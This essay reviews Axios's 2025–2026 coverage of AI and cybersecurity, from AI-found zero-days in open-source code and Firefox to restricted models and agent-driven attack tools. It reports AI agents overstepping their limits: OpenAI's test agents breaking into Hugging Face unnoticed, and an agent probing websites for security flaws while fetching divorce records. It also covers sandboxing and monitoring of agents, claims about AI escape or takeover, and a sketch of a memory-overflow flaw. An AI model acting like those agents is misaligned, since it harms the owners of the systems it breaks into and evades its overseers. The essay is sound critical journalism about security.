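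"High" is the second-highest of OpenAI's risk levels. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reports that a model at that level might write working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or help with complex intrusions meant to have physical effects. Axios gave the rank but not this definition, so its readers couldn't tell how far a score on puzzles was from the attacks OpenAI feared. The Axios headline was also firmer than OpenAI's quoted statement that it was planning "as though" each new model could reach that level.

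The story did include the useful caveat that OpenAI hadn't said when it expected such a model or what kind it would be. A second caveat came from Fouad Matin of OpenAI, the only person interviewed. He explained that the danger came from models working longer without a break, which lets them try one attack after another, but added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That is reassuring about well-run networks, but less so about the many water utilities Sabin had described in 2024.

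### Five hundred flaws in open-source code

On February 5, 2026, Sabin reported in an Axios exclusive, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, that Claude Opus 4.6, released that day, had found more than 500 high-severity zero-days in open-source code. Zero-days are flaws that the people responsible for fixing them don't yet know about.

Anthropic published its method the same day. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude in a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects and ordinary tools for finding bugs, and gave it no special instructions on using them. They concentrated on flaws that corrupt a program's memory, which are fairly easy to confirm because the program crashes or a checking tool catches the error. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked what was left. People checked each flaw before reporting it, first Anthropic's researchers and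 later outsiders the company brought in.

They described three flaws in detail. One was in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images, whose programmers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF compression keeps a table of patterns it has already encountered and replaces repeated ones with short codes. When the table fills up, the program inserts an extra marker to clear it. Claude found that someone could deliberately fill the table to make the compressed output larger than the input, so that it overflowed the memory set aside for it. Claude then produced a working demonstration. A fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs, would be unlikely to produce the right sequence.

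Claude tried fuzzing GhostScript, which processes PDF files, and reading its code, but found no vulnerabilities. It then searched the commit history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

Many readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were unimpressed. In the thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), a user called _tk_ objected that Anthropic might have picked its three examples for effect, and asked for a full list with severity scores. Another, Topfi, would have preferred five to ten fully documented cases, including responses from the code's maintainers. Someone else wrote "This is an ad", but gave no evidence that anyone had paid for the story. Several people brought up Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used curl project, and one said a flood of false security reports had led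 him to close its reward programme.

Sabin had already reported that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher validated every flaw. Publishing the details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, and maintainers had patched the three that Anthropic described. But confirming that a flaw exists doesn't establish how serious it is, and both the count and the label "high-severity" came from Anthropic, which sells the model. Sabin quoted nobody outside the company. Her "Reality check" covered Anthropic's new controls against misuse rather than the claim itself. The company admitted that the controls would get in the way of some legitimate research.

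Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, defended the claim. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted on his blog, Ptacek argued that finding flaws may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem, because it depends on known patterns, there are plenty of public examples to learn from, and the model can test each guess and try again. He added that the AI companies had no reason to fake such results because they had enough money to buy them. The technical argument is strong. The argument about money is weaker, because most of the critics suspected exaggeration rather than fraud, and rich companies also exaggerate.

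Better evidence came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Anthropic chose Firefox because it was a harder target than the earlier projects. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory flaw in the part of the browser that runs code from websites. By the time Anthropic's staff had confirmed and submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Over two weeks, Claude went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports.

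Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirmed that 22 of these were security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla agreed that people had good reason to distrust AI bug reports, but said these reports were different because each came with a small test case its engineers could run. The maintainers had now published their own count and severity ratings, much as _tk_ and Topfi had asked.

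Only a fifth of the 112 Firefox reports were security flaws. That isn't a fair error rate for the original 500, because Mozilla had told Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking it first. The Firefox results show that Claude could find serious flaws in well-tested code, which makes the earlier claim much more believable, but they aren't an audit of the 500. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) mixed the two sets together by counting the 112 Firefox reports among the 500. They can't all belong there, since about 90 weren't security flaws.

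That follow-up was otherwise the more informative of the two Axios stories, largely because it included an interview with Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who had to deal with the bugs. He said that his colleagues had mobilised as if for a security incident to sort through the reports. He added that a single vulnerability, even a severe one, "is not enough to hack Firefox", because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. Anthropic's own experiment supports this point. Its researchers had Claude try several hundred times to turn the flaws into attacks, at a cost of about $4,000, and it succeeded with two. Both attacks worked only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. Anthropic didn't expect models to stay so much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

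Axios ended its article by warning that small open-source projects, which lack Mozilla's resources, may not keep up if AI tools send them ever more reports that all look plausible.

### Would AI hurt the security industry?

In late February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, and investors sold shares in cybersecurity companies. On February 23, Sabin wrote in *AI apocalypse isn't coming for cybersecurity industry* (2026) that AI was unlikely to affect these companies as dramatically as others.

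The think tank CSIS took a similar view of the sell-off. Its paper *AI-Driven Code Analysis* pointed out that the tool examines code before anyone uses it, while many security companies sell products that catch intruders in running systems. A better code scanner doesn't replace those products. Share prices recovered within days. CSIS did think investors had a real concern, since later models might compete more directly.

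Three days after her reassuring story, Sabin reported in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that former officials and leading experts agreed a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming. The two stories are compatible, because a wave of attacks would give companies more reason to buy security products. Security vendors therefore also have a reason to predict such attacks. The previous December, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks had said he expected attackers to outpace defenders in using AI. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), Sabin called that "partly a sales pitch", though also a "remarkable reality check" from a company that sells the defences.

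Sabin treated the cybersecurity industry's future as an open question. In August 2025, executives told Axios that their industry was less protected from AI-driven job disruption than they had once believed. At the 2026 RSA Conference, Geordie AI won the main startup competition with a platform for AI agents, a category that had barely existed a year before. In her *Thought Bubble* from the conference, Sabin was still watching whether the turmoil in the wider software market would spread further into cybersecurity.

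## Covering AI-run attacks and misbehaving agents, April to December 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would give it only to selected organisations. That spring, Sabin wrote mostly about what such models could do in tests. From late July she reported more often on intrusions into real networks. Criminals and spies used AI agents to carry out some of these, while in others AI companies' own agents went beyond their instructions during testing.

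### Restricted access to Mythos

The first report, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), relied almost entirely on Anthropic's blog post, one of its officials and an interview with Logan Graham. Mythos reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases. Opus 4.6 had produced only two working attacks in several hundred attempts on Firefox. The tests differed too much to measure the improvement, but models had clearly become better at exploiting flaws. More than 40 organisations got access to Mythos to check their own code and open-source software.

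Graham expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. Axios soon updated the article to add that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies, which made his estimate look too long.

A week later, Sabin led with the difficulty of helping water systems and gas suppliers benefit from Mythos, a problem Anthropic could not solve by choosing its customers carefully. These operators have a lot to gain from a tool that finds old flaws, and CISA would normally help them benefit from it. But the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff and money, and it was in a legal fight with Anthropic after designating the company a supply chain risk. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Sabin because of the lawsuit, and CISA would not comment either. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks explained that equipment on a cargo ship or cell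 tower is also harder to update than ordinary software. The following week, Sabin reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA but the agency did not have access to Mythos.

Other items in the April 14 edition put the threat from Mythos in proportion. Hackers linked to Iran were already attacking American water and energy companies through internet-connected industrial controllers. The FBI's annual report counted $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, about 4 percent of it from incidents involving AI. The true share may be higher, since victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

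By April 21, Sabin had spoken to companies testing Mythos or GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had just released to vetted partners. They told her that the new models were not radically more capable than earlier ones but worked faster and more often turned a flaw into a working attack. She also cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos completed 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack, from scouting a network to taking it over, though only in some runs. Some of the institute's tests allowed 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Sabin noted that not every company or attacker could afford that.

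She told readers that two of the firms praising OpenAI's model, Semgrep and Socket, had received grants from OpenAI. She also quoted Andrew Rubin, the chief executive of Illumio, as saying it was "game over" if attackers moved at machine speed and defenders at human speed. Illumio sells software that stops intruders from spreading inside a network, so his warning against relying on keeping them out also promoted his company's product. Axios later corrected the story to say that Rubin had based his analysis on conversations with others in the industry and had not used Mythos himself. The correction mattered because the story presented its main finding as the view of early users.

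In June, Sabin reported several times on the limits of restricting access to AI models. On June 9, Sabin reported that AI companies were converging on selective access. That same day, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public, with safeguards against hacking. Two weeks later, Sabin led with GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-source model, and a warning from leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. American companies can restrict who uses their own models, but not who uses a model that anyone can download. By July 14, Sabin was reporting that three barriers to criminals' use of AI had begun to fall: restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics that still worked.

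### From benchmarks to Hugging Face

Capture-the-flag scores had supplied much of the evidence in Axios's 2025 stories about AI hacking. The July 7 edition of Sabin's newsletter led with the argument that such tests had become too easy for AI models. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said the company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wanted tests that measure longer attacks in realistic networks, including the effort and money those attacks take. Slater sells that kind of testing, but Mitre's researchers had made much the same objection to staged exercises the year before.

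Two weeks later, Sabin had a real case to cover. During a test for which OpenAI's researchers had switched off safeguards, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On July 28, Sabin called it "the warning shot defenders have been afraid was coming". She cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's "dayslong hacking spree" until after the FBI was notified, and a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours when a person would have needed weeks. She did not explain the difference between days and hours, though the reports could both be right if the attack on Hugging Face was part of a longer episode.

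Her main caveat, the missing safeguards, matters less than it might seem to because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards too. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this was "trivial". Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs predicted in the story that hackers would spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, with few new techniques. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) described the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat conference in August.

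Protecting the AI tools that companies already used was a main topic at Black Hat. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reported that hackers were stealing and reselling logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A stolen account hides an attacker among a company's own agents, which people expect to be active at odd hours. The company also pays for the attacker's tokens, which weakens the cost barrier that Sabin had described in April. The security company CrowdStrike had seen one group send nearly 200,000 requests through a corporate AI account in two minutes. It also reported an 89 percent increase in attacks using AI, but Axios did not give the underlying number of attacks.

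Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, told Axios there that he thought this would become "the No. 1 attack vector", meaning the most common way in. A month later, Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) quoted him from an interview at the same conference in almost the same words, but this time predicting that hackers would attack companies' AI agents. If this was a single remark, Axios used it to support two different forecasts, since a thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password has not hacked an agent. The September article did note that in many recent incidents agents had acted in unintended ways and had not attacked one another.

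### When an ordinary task leads to hacking

At the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release testing. Researchers at Transluce and Corridor had also found new incidents involving government websites, including American and Canadian ones. Sabin (2026) reported both on October 3 in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*. She cautioned that a notice does not confirm a break-in, and that in many of the newly reported cases the agents had visited public databases and websites.

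Her main source was Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security startup Corridor and an author of the Transluce report. The year before, Sabin had reported exclusively that Alex Stamos was joining Corridor. Cable told her that the hacks were "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and used kinds of weakness that defenders had understood for decades. His assessment is more credible because he runs a security company and could have gained from making the hacks sound worse.

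Cable was more worried about when the hacking happened. In one case, an agent asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws to get the records. Cable found it "quite concerning" that this happened at all. The hacking may have taken little skill, but the person who assigned the task had no reason to expect it. A company that restricts only its security agents would therefore miss part of the problem. Cable wanted the companies that deploy agents and the companies that test them to monitor what the agents do.

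In *Forget the sandbox*, published October 13, Sabin (2026) examined how to control AI agents. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program away from sensitive systems. It works less well for agents, because they often need outside tools and data to be useful and can misuse that access without leaving the sandbox. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at the AI search company Perplexity, told her that his team was developing finer limits on access and separate AI systems to watch the agents. He added that the best approach might change within months. The story covered new ways to test whether agents obey restrictions but gave no results on how often they did.

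### Artex and Cairn

By November, hackers were using free programs that direct AI agents through an attack. A user names a target and a goal, such as getting into a company's network. The agents then make a plan, search for weak points and try ordinary hacking tools, sharing what they learn and changing the plan when something fails. On November 18, Sabin covered two of these programs, Artex and Cairn, in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026).

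Most of her evidence came from reports that the FBI and several companies had just published:

| Source | What it reported |
|---|---|
| FBI | Some intrusions with Artex went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours |
| CrowdStrike | One group used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October |
| Palo Alto Networks | Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations between August and September |
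| Google | Hackers used Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector |
| Amazon | Hackers used Artex to steal access to AI models, then used the models in further attacks |

Privileged access is the kind of control an administrator has, so an intruder who gets it can do great damage. The FBI's figure describes only some of the intrusions, so it doesn't show what a typical one was like. CrowdStrike's figure counts the organisations that the group targeted, and Sabin did not report how many the group broke into. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a single company's account of its own model, because several organisations observed attacks on real networks, although some may have been watching the same hackers.

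John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that firms that help hacking victims were at full capacity and that some were turning cases away. He also said that autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. Easier detection helps only a company that can respond quickly. A thief may need only enough time to copy valuable data, and Hultquist warned that state-backed hackers could disrupt critical systems before anyone stopped them.

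Sabin used her "Reality check" to caution readers against blaming AI for all of that week's problems. Microsoft, Apple, Chase, United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency were among those that had reported outages, but there was no clear evidence of AI-assisted hacking. An unknown group had also infected about 178 major websites with cryptocurrency-stealing malware in less than a day, through an experimentation platform they shared called Optimizely Web. AI did not seem to be involved in that attack either. Like Artex, the malware campaign reached many victims quickly. Attackers can reach that scale through one widely used supplier without using agents.

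She described the tools as free to download, which was still true in practice, but did not mention that Artex's developer had removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 and said it would become closed source. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) covered the removal on December 4, using research published by the security company Intezer. Between June 1 and November 24, the researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Somebody had posted an English translation on the day the original was removed.

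Many of the control panels belong to researchers and red teams rather than hackers, and one that moves to a new internet address counts twice. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data, which is a better guide to how many were running at about the same time. New panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. The Hacker News wrote that taking down the code had sped up the tool's spread. The removal did fail to stop it, but Artex was also getting a lot of publicity that autumn and might have spread as quickly if the developer had left the code up.

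### Old defences at a new speed

Sabin ended her October and November stories with seemingly opposite conclusions. In October, she wrote that network defence "doesn't change just because the technology carrying out the attacks is new". Six weeks later, she wrote that security teams "may need to fundamentally change their defenses".

The difference comes partly from the events. The October story was about agents that used simple methods during tests, often on public websites, while the November story was about people who wanted to break in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority in the field, examined the second kind of attack. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse (2026), quoted its findings in his weekly newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave attackers no capability that they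 would normally lack, but attackers could work more quickly and persistently at low cost.

The October conclusion about which defences to use holds up well. Companies still need to fix known flaws, replace leaked passwords and limit what each account can reach. But a company that takes a day to replace a leaked password is too slow to stop an intruder who gets privileged access in three hours. Companies may need software that cuts off an account without human approval, which would be a large change for many security teams. Sabin's two statements are compatible if the first is about which protections a company needs and the second is about how fast it must apply them. She did not draw that distinction, and in November she did not say which changes she had in mind.

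She had been making both points since April. In an April 21 story, she warned that attacks could outpace "defenses designed for human-scale attacks", and in July she noted that defenders already had tools against many of the methods used on Hugging Face. The November line is therefore mostly a change of emphasis.

### The "terrifying" headline

The word "terrifying" appears in the headline of the November story but not in the text. Editors often write or change headlines, so the word may not have been Sabin's choice. It conflicts somewhat with the worry she expressed in 2024 about numbing readers with talk of an apocalypse.

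CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, had published the case against alarm two months earlier. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the summer's incidents seriously but thought people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and escape, because they need machines found almost only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work or escape the police.

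These are good objections to stories about AI seizing control of the internet, but Sabin's November story made no such claim. Tait's point about hardware also does not help a company facing Artex, because the hackers can use a smaller open model or someone else's account. The headline is harder to defend, because a reader could easily take it to mean that little could be done. Johnson, by contrast, quoted Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, on practical steps such as monitoring agents and restricting their permissions. Sabin had given much the same advice in October but left it out of the November story.

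### Government alerts and company data

Sabin's sources in 2026 fell roughly into AI companies, threat intelligence firms (which track hackers and publish or sell their findings), outside researchers and government agencies. For government, she relied mostly on published warnings, though officials sometimes spoke to her. In April, for example, Cyber Command's chief AI officer told her that the command would use the strongest models available, whatever their country of origin. In the same edition, she asked CISA employees to contact her confidentially about the agency's internal workings.

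Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell security, and an exclusive in the October 13 edition shows both its value and its limits. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, told Sabin that the number of exposed systems running AI-related software had risen 63 percent in nine months, from roughly 164,000 to nearly 268,000. Few others could have produced this count. The most common product was n8n, with nearly 114,000 installations, about 77,000 of which ran versions affected by at least one recently disclosed critical flaw.

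Sabin pointed out that this does not establish whether hackers could exploit them. The label "AI-related" may be too broad for n8n, a general tool for automating work that can connect to AI agents but does not have to. She did not say whether Censys had looked for the same 44 products on both dates. If it had added some, part of the increase would come from the longer list. Both people she quoted worked for Censys.

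One of Sabin's two interviews for the November story was with Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, the threat intelligence and consulting arm of Palo Alto Networks (he is not the Rubin who runs Illumio). He told her that his team was seeing "more active attacks than ever". Unit 42 sells help to companies under attack, so the message suits its business. Palo Alto Networks has separately published a discussion between him and Sabin, *Axios and Unit 42’s Sam Rubin Discuss Disruptive Cyberattacks*.

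In July, a scammer posing as a recruiter emailed Sabin to offer her a job at Palo Alto Networks as director of cyber intelligence and editorial strategy. The email included detailed information about her career. Sabin told readers that AI makes this kind of personalised scam possible, although nothing she described proved that AI had written the email. She found the real recruiter on LinkedIn, who confirmed that someone was impersonating her. Sabin advised readers to check the sender's address and contact the supposed sender on another platform.
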